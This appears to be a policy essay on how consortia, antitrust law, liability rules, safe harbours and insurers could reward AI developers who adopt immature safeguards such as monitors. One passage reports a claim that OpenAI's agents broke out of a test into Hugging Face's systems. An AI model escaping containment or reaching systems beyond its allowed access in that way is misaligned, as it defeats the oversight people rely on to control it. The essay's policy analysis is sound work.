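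The fullest account of the authority's planned work is a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, though some in the group doubted it had the resources. The group had not settled membership either, but 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers.

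Accrediting auditors is the part most likely to help an early adopter, particularly now that the White House accord commits six companies to outside audits. A developer that invites auditors in now has to explain its systems to people who may never have done an audit like this, and the next developer benefits from their experience. A common training scheme would spread that work among developers. Rules on carrying out voluntary commitments could also help if they made vague promises comparable. But an authority without enforcement powers can't make anyone adopt a safeguard, and Meta's customers would notice no difference.

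Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest, but so do they. A rule requiring every model to pass $20 million worth of tests would be a nuisance to Google and could put a small competitor out of business.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. It proposes that AI companies pay for common testing equipment, while money from outside the industry pays for deciding what counts as safe. This is a good division because a company gains little by corrupting test software that everybody can inspect, but could gain a great deal by weakening a standard. The proposal leaves open who outside the industry would pay.

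Testing alone wouldn't be enough either. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, says that outside evaluators can find problems but can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix those problems.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most encouraging precedent comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American companies that operated nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

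INPO's main tool is peer review. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at a plant watching how people work. The team also interviews the plant's staff, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the plant an overall grade. INPO keeps the report confidential but presents the grades at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant has done badly is in the room when the others see its grade.

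The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the shared risk that made companies put up with INPO's oversight. Another serious accident anywhere might have led the government or the public to close every plant, including the good ones. The companies also shared the financial risk directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute. The limit on that contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now around $158 million. The companies' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and charges higher premiums to those with poor INPO grades.

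Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO wrote bluntly to the company's board about its management only after the shutdown, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's backing.

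American reactors improved from under 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to nearly 90% in 2000, largely because they spent less time shut down. It's hard to say how much INPO contributed, since all operators joined at once, leaving no comparison group. Regulation also became stricter after the accident, and Davis and Wolfram (2012) attributed an improvement of about 10% in operating performance to the later deregulation and consolidation of the electricity market.

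AI developers share some of the same risk, because a disaster with one company's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But most electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers, and they lost no sales by explaining their procedures to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for the same customers and researchers. An AI version of INPO would find it harder to borrow engineers from one company for two weeks and let them look at everything at a rival.

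Confidentiality might transfer better. INPO's members accepted candid reports partly because the public would never read them, and AI developers might accept them on the same terms. But the public would have to take the results on trust, which would be hard for people who already distrust AI companies.

### Responsible Care and its free riders

The American chemical industry set up a scheme with similar aims but weaker enforcement. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies worried that one firm's carelessness would ruin the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and process safety. Members assessed their own progress, and at first there were no outside inspections or real penalties for doing badly.

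King and Lenox (2000) tested whether it worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Large plants emit more than small ones, so they estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved relative to that benchmark.

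Members improved more slowly. They were also dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, so the scheme seems to have attracted firms that needed a better image. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies could join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a less favorable result. They looked at emissions from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies having chosen whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme.

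The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Over the same years, membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. The reason may be that an explosion hurts the company and becomes public, whereas a little extra pollution saves money and goes unnoticed. If so, a voluntary AI consortium without sanctions could do quite well at preventing failures that embarrass the developer, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but would do badly at sustaining a monitor that members can quietly run less often. The evidence for this explanation is thin, but it fits the companies' likely incentives.

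The association eventually required members to have outside certification. By then the scheme had been running for well over a decade.

### How carmakers used a joint programme

A consortium can also slow a technology down, even when it pools research and patents in a way that looks helpful for an immature safety technique. In the 1950s, after scientists linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust, the American carmakers agreed to work together on pollution controls through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. They shared research and, from 1955, let each other use their pollution-control patents royalty-free.

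In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the association and the four big carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete over pollution controls and to install them only on dates they all accepted. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted cars nationwide with a device that stops fumes escaping from the crankcase for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. They had also told California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from other manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers then met the earlier date with their own designs.

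The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents to anyone royalty-free.

If the government was right, the joint programme removed both the penalty and the reward for going first. A carmaker with a better device would have had to give it to its rivals at once and wait for them before fitting it. Customers weren't asking for pollution controls either, so the four companies could all save money by moving slowly together. Regulators believed them for years because nobody else seemed to know what was possible. Suppliers outside the arrangement ended the delay in California.

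Common adoption dates help AI developers avoid going first, but the companies choose the date, and all of them save money by choosing a later one. When a consortium of developers declares a monitoring method unready, it may be giving an honest technical opinion or delaying to save money. Independent researchers with access to the models would make it much easier to tell which.

### Cooperation and antitrust law

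Antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts won't consider justifications for them. A promise among developers to hold back their models resembles a limit on output.

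Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of antitrust law. A company that loses such a case may owe three times the damage it caused. Private plaintiffs and individual states can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

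Felstead points out that a pause agreement cannot work without firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, all of which help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. He thinks the arrangement would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with a common auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

How much antitrust concerns discourage ordinary safety work is disputed. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum's members have cautiously discussed how to detect distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its answers, but not how to counter it. In testimony, the Forum's director blamed antitrust concerns. In-house lawyers apparently give the same reason for stopping researchers from contacting their counterparts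 at other companies. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and legal risk is a convenient excuse for not cooperating with a rival. But the uncertainty is real, because the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and had not replaced them when Just Security published its article in August 2026.

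Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It follows a 2015 law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks. The bill would cover six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, theft of models by China and three other countries, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies could share information about these risks, help each other address them, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model.

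They would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. They would also need internal controls on how they used a rival's information, and would have to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse. An article in Just Security argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers are not neutral, since they had worked on an earlier proposal and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors.

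The condition about making risks worse would probably have kept the bill from protecting what the carmakers allegedly did. The bill protects companies that delay a dangerous product, but the carmakers were accused of delaying the safety device. A court might find it harder to distinguish these two kinds of delay in AI. For example, developers could agree to hold back a new monitoring system until it produces fewer false alarms, and sincerely believe that this is safer.

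Supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill, but by mid-September *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described the effort in the past tense. The FTC's chairman has objected to an exemption, and OpenAI says it doesn't need one.

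Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also opposed it. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several who think the rule of reason is already enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, and one who suggests that a standards body could work within existing law. Another said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common answer was that the agencies should issue guidance and reply promptly to companies that ask whether a plan is legal. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, has asked the agencies for guidance on standards and safety testing.

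Guidance would be quick and easy to change, but it can't stop private lawsuits. That was one reason Congress passed the 2015 law, even though the agencies had announced a year and a half earlier that sharing information about cyberattacks was fine. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies obeying a legal duty aren't conspiring, but he doesn't expect one soon.

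A consortium may need an antitrust exemption less than researchers who phone each other informally. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies notify the government of a joint research venture. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a company that loses pays only actual damages rather than triple. Just Security considers this process too slow and formal for urgent threats, but it looks adequate for a body with a charter, a budget and a five-year plan to build test suites.

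The legal risk depends far more on what members agree to do than on whether they call it safety. A rough ranking of agreements by legal risk might look like this.

| What members agree to do | Risk under current law | Would the Banks–Schiff bill help? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test suites and monitoring code for anyone to use | Low | Hardly necessary |
| Share records of attacks and failures | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans | Yes, for the six listed risks |
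| Meet a minimum standard that anyone may exceed | Moderate | Probably, for the listed risks |
| Hold back a dangerous model together | High | Yes, after notifying the government |
| Not adopt a safeguard before a set date | High | Probably not |
| Charge customers the same fee for safeguards | Very high | No |

The plan in which one developer tests a technique for a year while five others wait therefore needs careful wording. The five can promise to pay their share and to adopt the technique by a certain date if it passes the test, but they should not promise to hold off until then. The contract should let any member adopt the technique early and advertise that it has done so, and the tester should publish its results at the same time as it sends them to the others.

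## Writing liability rules that do not punish early adopters

If one developer tests a safeguard for five others, the five can reimburse its computing costs. But if the safeguard fails during the test and somebody gets hurt, the victim will sue the tester, and probably not the rivals waiting for its results. How much the tester stands to lose depends on the rules courts use to decide whether a company was careful enough, and legislatures can change those rules.

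### Two developers after an accident

Suppose criminals trick two developers' AI agents into emptying people's bank accounts. Developer A was running a new monitor, which missed the warning signs. Developer B had no monitor, and neither did most of the industry. The victims sue both for negligence. They have to prove that each developer owed them a duty of care and did less than a reasonable company would have done, that this failure caused the theft, and that they lost money.

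B can raise the custom defence, the argument that it was careful enough because it did what its industry normally does. In theory A has a stronger defence, since it did all of that and more. But A also has months of test reports listing the kinds of theft its monitor misses, and perhaps an email from the engineer who made the alarm less sensitive because customers complained about false positives. The victims' lawyers can demand these documents before trial. B has no similar documents to hand over because it never tested a monitor.

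A's position gets much worse if the monitor replaced something customary, such as a person who approved large payments, because A can no longer argue that it did everything its rivals did. Parchomovsky and Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that courts' reliance on custom works like a tax on innovators and a subsidy for those who copy familiar methods. A defendant who departed from a safety custom is presumed negligent and has to persuade the court otherwise.

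Their example is a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method causes permanent spinal damage in 2% of patients, compared with 5% for the customary treatment, and costs the same. Suppose each injury leads to a claim for $1 million. Among 1,000 patients, the customary treatment injures 50, and the doctors who used it may owe nothing because they followed custom. Jane's method injures 20, and she may owe $20 million.

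Parchomovsky and Stein add that some rules of evidence make this worse. Under the Frye doctrine, which many state courts follow, a judge excludes expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus. The judge might therefore bar the expert who best understands A's new monitor from explaining it to a jury.

They propose two remedies. Courts could stop giving custom special weight and compare the costs and benefits of what the defendant did with those of the alternatives. Or courts could keep the custom rules but give a good innovation the same status as a custom. The first would be fairer to Jane, but relying on custom makes trials more predictable and protects defendants from jurors' biases.

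The example shows the direction of the incentive better than its size. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that many innovations, especially large improvements, appear anyway. Their example also involves a doctor, and custom counts most in medicine because courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do. In most other negligence cases, custom is only evidence of what is reasonable, so an AI developer probably faces a milder version of Jane's problem. Suing over a defective product instead of for negligence might not change much. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, explains that since 1998 the leading guidance for American judges has treated design defects much like negligence.

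Custom is also hard to apply as a standard in an industry with so few leading companies. If three of six frontier developers run a monitor, either side in a lawsuit can claim that custom supports its position, and one more adopter could be enough to establish a custom of running one.

### The tugs without radios

The best-known American case on custom began in March 1928, when two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but the weather was fair and they kept going. By noon the next day they were in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and its pumps failed. Rescuers took off both crews, but both barges sank with their cargo.

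A government weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts by radio at ten every morning and evening. Four other tows took shelter behind the breakwater that afternoon, the first after its master received a forecast of rising winds and saw his barometer falling. The evening forecast was worse, but the masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radio receivers weren't working. The masters owned the sets, which the judge called "partly a toy", and the tug company neither supplied nor checked them.

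In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit ruled that a tug company could not excuse its failure to equip its tugs with radio receivers by pointing out that most of the trade had done no better. Only one company on the coast supplied them as a matter of policy. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. A good receiver was cheap and, if maintained, fairly reliable. Tugs especially needed storm warnings because they couldn't easily dodge a storm while towing half a mile of barges.

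The barges were in poor condition too. One had faulty steam tubes, and loose coal had clogged the other's pumps. The appeals court upheld a ruling that the tugs and barges were jointly liable to the owners of the coal, and that each tug owed half the damages for its lost barge.

The decision gives early adopters some help. The company that had already installed radios had unintentionally produced evidence against everyone else. Similarly, a rival would find it harder to argue in court that screening for weapons requests is impractical now that Anthropic has published a much cheaper design for its classifiers. The decision is less encouraging for a developer that installs a safeguard and then neglects it, since the tugs in the case did have radios on board.

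In another barge case, in 1947, Hand expressed his view of negligence as a formula. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, but it shows how leaving out a safeguard can become negligent as the safeguard gets cheaper. Suppose the classifier that would have cost a developer $237 million a year in 2025, and $10 million in 2026, prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. Going without it would be negligent in 2026 but not in 2025.

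The early adopter in this example spends $237 million when the law requires nothing. It makes the classifier cheaper, which creates a legal duty for its rivals, but they can meet it for $10 million.

Even then, the pressure on rivals is uncertain. Hand's reasoning depended on the radio being cheap and reliable, and an immature safety technique is not cheap or reliable. His evidence was also unusually good, because four tows had sheltered from the same storm and the *Montrose*'s own master testified that he would have too had he heard such a forecast. A victim of an AI-assisted attack would have to show that a classifier known to miss some attacks would have caught this one.

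Judges are also reluctant to condemn an entire trade. In a 1996 case about boat building, a federal appeals court warned against finding that an industry had lagged without good reason. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Courts and legislatures in several states reacted badly to that decision.

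The appeal ruling came more than four years after the storm. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers in about a year, so a court on the same timetable would be ruling on a technique that developers had long since replaced.

### Designing a safe harbour

A legislature that wants to reassure early adopters before an accident happens can write a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability or penalties if it followed a stated practice. Two American laws are useful models. The SAFETY Act, passed in 2002, protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, including software and services, and offers temporary protection for technologies still being tested. An Ohio law that took effect in November 2018 protects businesses with good cybersecurity when someone steals personal data from them.

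| | SAFETY Act, full designation | SAFETY Act, testing designation | Ohio's cybersecurity defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns protection | Selling a useful anti-terrorism technology | Trying out a promising one | Following a written security programme based on a recognised framework |
| Who decides | Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in advance | DHS, in advance | A court, after the breach |
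| What it limits | Total damages after a terrorist attack | The same | Negligence and privacy claims |
| How long it lasts | Five to eight years, and indefinitely for sales made in that time | Usually up to 36 months | As long as the programme conforms |

To use Ohio's defence, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written programme that reasonably conforms to an "industry recognized cybersecurity framework", according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02 Safe harbor requirements* (2018). This encourages laggards to catch up but does little for a company trying a method that no framework includes yet. The company may even have to show that its programme still conforms to the framework despite the new method.

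The SAFETY Act's criteria suit immature techniques better. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), officials consider whether the seller's possible liability is extremely large or hard to quantify, whether the technology would probably go unused without the Act's protection, and how much danger the public would face without the technology. They also consider whatever scientific studies are feasible. A technology doesn't have to meet every criterion.

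A full designation still requires decent evidence, which for a new technology can often come only from use. The testing designation is meant to solve this problem by protecting trial deployments that collect the missing data, as DHS explains in *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*. Its examples, from 2011 and 2012, include an explosives detector, a machine for decontaminating mail and security arrangements for baseball's All-Star Game. DHS can limit where and how the seller uses the technology, and can end the designation at any time.

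An AI version could cover a new monitor on a stated share of traffic for 18 months if the developer keeps its old safeguard running wherever it can. The developer would submit a test plan first and report every serious miss within, say, 30 days.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2006) give DHS 30 days to check that an application for certification is complete, then 90 days to decide, with a possible extension of 45. The process can take about five and a half months, which is a long time for software that its developer may revise every week. In return, the seller knows what liability protection it has before anything goes wrong.

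Ohio's law removes this wait but leaves businesses unsure whether they qualify. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that some approved frameworks, including those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have no standard certification process, so a business may struggle to prove that it conforms. Another firm, KMK Law, expected "reasonably conforms" to be mostly a question of fact. A business may therefore have to fight much of the lawsuit before it learns whether it has a defence.

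For an immature AI technique, the certifier would need to know the field well and have no financial interest in approving the trial. A government testing institute would be a reasonable choice if it had the staff. Its approval should cover the plan for the trial, since it can't yet know whether the technique works.

Under the SAFETY Act, victims of a terrorist attack can sue only the seller of a designated technology, not the customers who used it. They can't get punitive damages, and they can claim for pain and suffering only if they were physically injured. The seller's total liability can't exceed the amount of insurance that DHS required it to buy. DHS can also certify a technology as safe and effective. Courts then presume that the seller has a complete defence, unless victims show by clear and convincing evidence that it deliberately deceived DHS in its application.

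Ohio's defence is narrower. KMK Law notes that it doesn't apply to breach-of-contract claims or Federal Trade Commission enforcement. The Akron Legal News reported that the law also leaves unclear what a successful defence achieves at trial, and one of the law's supporters in the state senate agreed that it isn't really a safe harbour.

An AI safe harbour should cover only harm connected with the technique being tested, such as harm that results when a monitor freezes a hospital's AI agent by mistake or misses an attack that the previous version would have caught. Otherwise a developer could run a small trial of a new monitor and claim protection for the whole product.

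A testing designation covers only attacks that happen during its term. A full designation lasts five to eight years, and anything sold in that time stays protected permanently. If the seller changes the technology so much that the original description no longer fits, it has to notify DHS, but the change counts as approved if DHS doesn't respond within 60 days. Ohio gives businesses a year to catch up when the framework they follow is revised.

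The testing designation's rules fit AI safeguards much better, because safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitors did not exist five years ago. Protection should also lapse if a developer hides a fault, which would give developers a reason to keep reporting problems.

Suppose DHS requires a seller to carry $100 million of insurance, and an attack causes $1 billion of damage for which the seller would otherwise have been liable. The seller pays at most $100 million, and the remaining $900 million falls on the victims, their own insurers or taxpayers. Under the regulations, the cap holds even if the seller never bought the insurance, though DHS can then withdraw the designation. A legislature copying this law for AI should at least make the cap conditional on buying the insurance, and state openly who pays for losses above it.

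### Uptake, and a test in court that never finished

Companies want this kind of protection. DHS approved more than 1,000 technologies in the programme's first 15 years, HSToday reported, or around 67 a year. It approved another 75 in 2025, according to UAS Vision's summary, *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. Many approvals went to the security programmes of places such as Chicago's Soldier Field stadium, so the Act protects much more than new inventions.

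These counts don't show how many of the technologies would have been sold anyway. Soldier Field, for example, would almost certainly have had guards regardless. A better test would compare how many sellers went ahead among those that just qualified and those that just missed qualifying.

The only known attempt to use the Act in court followed the October 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel killed 58 people at a concert. Victims accused the hotel of inadequate security. In July 2018 its owner, MGM Resorts, sued hundreds of them, asking federal courts to declare that it wasn't liable. *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (Pashkoff, 2018) explains that MGM relied on its security contractor's designation rather than a protected technology of its own. MGM would have had to persuade a court that the shooting met the Act's definition of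 terrorism, and a win would have removed about 2,500 potential claims at once, according to The Conversation.

The suits appalled survivors. MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018) reported that one group accused MGM of "re-victimizing" them, while MGM said that years of litigation would serve nobody. In October 2019 MGM announced a settlement of up to $800 million, and it later dropped its suits. The legal commentary site JD Supra noted that this left the questions about the Act's scope unresolved. Companies that take reassurance from the Act must therefore rely mostly on its wording, since no court has confirmed how far its protection reaches. MGM's size and reputation may also have made it unusually willing to settle.

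Ohio's results are harder to judge because businesses don't register for the defence, so nobody can count how many improved their security to qualify. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, which suggests that legislators liked the idea but is little evidence of whether it prevented any breaches.

### The argument over AI companies' liability

On 15 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the House Financial Services Committee that AI companies were asking for an exemption and that Congress should not give them "a blank check on liability". He argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold the creators of AI liable for what they build.

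It isn't clear that the companies had asked for exactly the liability exemption Bessent described. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and that his plan included "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations between competitors sounds like relief from antitrust law, which would not affect victims' claims. But FedScoop also noted that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI, which is much closer to what Bessent described.

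Bessent returned to the subject on television on 21 September, after an Anthropic safety researcher had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Bessent complained that the companies were warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He blamed OpenAI's managers for the incident in which its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD yönetimi yapay zeka şirketlerine "sorumluluk kalkanı" sağlamayacak* also quotes him as saying that people are responsible, not AI.

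He is right that a general exemption would be a mistake, because a developer that never has to pay for harm to strangers has one less reason to buy any safeguard, mature or not. But ordinary liability doesn't reliably favour a developer that tried a new monitor over one that had none. The extinction example also weakens his argument, because nobody would survive to sue, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than any of these companies is worth.

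By October the debate had turned to which companies should pay. Sina's *特朗普拟以法律责任约束AI行业，失控模型谁担责成焦点* (2026) describes a coming dispute over whether losses from an out-of-control AI model should fall on its developer or on the business that deployed it. The court in 1932 held both the tugs and the barges responsible, and a modern court could also divide the loss. Dividing it would matter to an early adopter that sells its model to other businesses. If a customer switches off the new monitor to save money, the customer should bear most of the resulting loss.

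Legislators have proposed several narrower rules. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers. A certified developer could have cited its certificate in its defense when sued over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate that year. Its weakness was that certifiers would have competed for developers' business and might have gained customers by being lenient.

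In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how its model works and what its limits are. Protection in return for disclosure is attractive because an early adopter's test reports would then help it in court. But the bill is about professional advice, so it would do little for a developer trying out a biological weapons classifier. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced three months later, would instead let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law.

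Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. By trying to get past a model's safeguards, they may break the developer's terms of use and risk losing their account or being sued. In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to retaliate against researchers who test models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing faults. A developer can make this promise without waiting for Congress, although the promise doesn't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action. The developer also benefits because outsiders find its faults cheaply, which is most valuable to developers with the least mature safeguards.

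### Weak standards, paperwork and unpaid victims

Opponents of safe harbours worry that protection can preserve a weak technique. If a law protects developers that use a certain classifier, a developer that switches to something better loses that protection and is back in Jane's position. Developers may then keep the classifier for years after it has stopped being useful. Companies had a similar fear in the early days of the SAFETY Act, that official standards would exclude technologies that didn't fit them. DHS answered that it would use standards only where they applied and otherwise rely on methods such as laboratory and field tests, according to FindLaw's *DHS Issues Interim Rule Implementing the SAFETY Act*. Short terms of protection also help, but the most important precaution is to let a developer keep its protection during an approved trial of a replacement.

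A safe harbour may also reward companies for producing documents. DHS's *Developmental Testing and Evaluation (DT&E) Designation Test Plan Template* (2023) alone is 15 pages long. Some of this paperwork is worthwhile, because a developer that must define failure in advance can't easily change the definition later. Ohio sensibly requires a business to comply with its programme as well as write one, but compliance is hard to check from an office. A regulator could instead ask for test results, such as how many of 500 unseen attacks the safeguard stopped and how many harmless requests it blocked, and occasionally run the test itself. The process would still be easier for a large developer than for a small one.

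The hardest objection to answer is that liability protection leaves victims to pay. If damages are capped, victims bear any losses above the cap unless someone else covers them. A public fund could cover those losses at taxpayers' expense. That may be fair when the public gains most of the benefit from the trial, but it also gives the developer less reason to worry about the outcome. The law could require the developer to pay the first part of every claim, so that it still has a financial reason to prevent harm.

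Legislators could avoid much of the conflict by leaving compensation alone and removing only the extra penalties for trying a new technique. A developer that followed an approved trial plan would still pay for injuries it negligently caused, but it wouldn't owe punitive damages, and its reports of faults found during the trial couldn't be used to prove negligence. American courts already treat repairs similarly. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally can't prove a company's negligence by showing that it fixed a hazard after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

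Victims would also lose something under this rule, since a company's own reports are often their best evidence. They should still be able to see the records of the incident that injured them and use any report of a fault that the developer knew about and ignored. In the bank account case, A's list of thefts that its monitor missed in testing could not be used as evidence of whether A was careless, unless A knew about that particular weakness and ignored it.

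## Passing the cost to insurers, customers and governments

A safe harbour limits what an early adopter can lose in court, but the adopter still pays for computing and staff, and loses revenue when customers leave. Outsiders could offset some of these costs. An insurer can charge adopters lower premiums. A customer can refuse to buy a product without the safeguard, or pay more for one that has it. A government can fund the development of a technique or subsidise its first use.

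Each of them needs a way to check what it is paying for.

| Who pays | What the payer must be able to observe |
|---|---|
| Insurer, through lower premiums | Whether the safeguard is running, and whether companies that run it make fewer or smaller claims |
| Customer, through purchasing rules or a higher price | Whether the product it receives includes the safeguard, and how the safeguard does on tests the supplier hasn't seen |
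| Government, for development | Whether the tool works and others can use it |
| Government, for first use | How much the developer ran the safeguard, and what that cost beyond what it would have spent anyway |

It is easy to confirm that a developer owns a monitor, but much harder to confirm that the monitor checks every request or that anyone answers its alarms. American anaesthetists and their insurers faced the same difficulty in the 1980s.

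### Harvard's monitoring standards

Eichhorn (2020) recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* that in those days some anaesthetists still left the operating theatre for a break while a ventilator kept the patient breathing. If the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe, the patient could die before anybody noticed. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts.

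Harvard insured its own doctors, and its insurer began asking whether these accidents were preventable. A committee of anaesthetists reviewed past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, summarise the rules that followed in 1985. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously by at least one of several listed methods. Every ventilator needed an alarm that sounded if it came loose from the patient. The rules were mandatory, and *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the department had expected resistance but met none.

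Eichhorn, who had chaired the Harvard committee, took the rules to the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), which adopted a national version in October 1986. The ASA only "encouraged" the use of two devices that were then new: the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. Eichhorn explained in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* that the committee thought it impractical to require such expensive equipment, and was unsure how consistently it worked and whether manufacturers could supply enough. The ASA required continuous oximetry in 1989, once the devices were common.

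The ASA handled an immature technique sensibly by immediately requiring the cheap measures that most anaesthetists already took and giving the expensive ones three years to improve. It also deliberately called its rules "standards" instead of guidelines. Eichhorn writes that a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose in court, so the custom defence now worked against doctors who were slow to adopt them.

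### What the insurers paid for

In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved a deal between the state's anaesthetists and the Joint Underwriting Association, a state-controlled malpractice insurer. Anaesthetists who agreed to follow the ASA standards, and to use oximetry and capnography where appropriate, would get a discount of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy (Turpin 1990, *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*). The insurer set each specialty's premium as a multiple of what the lowest-risk doctors paid, and it also cut the anaesthetists' multiple.

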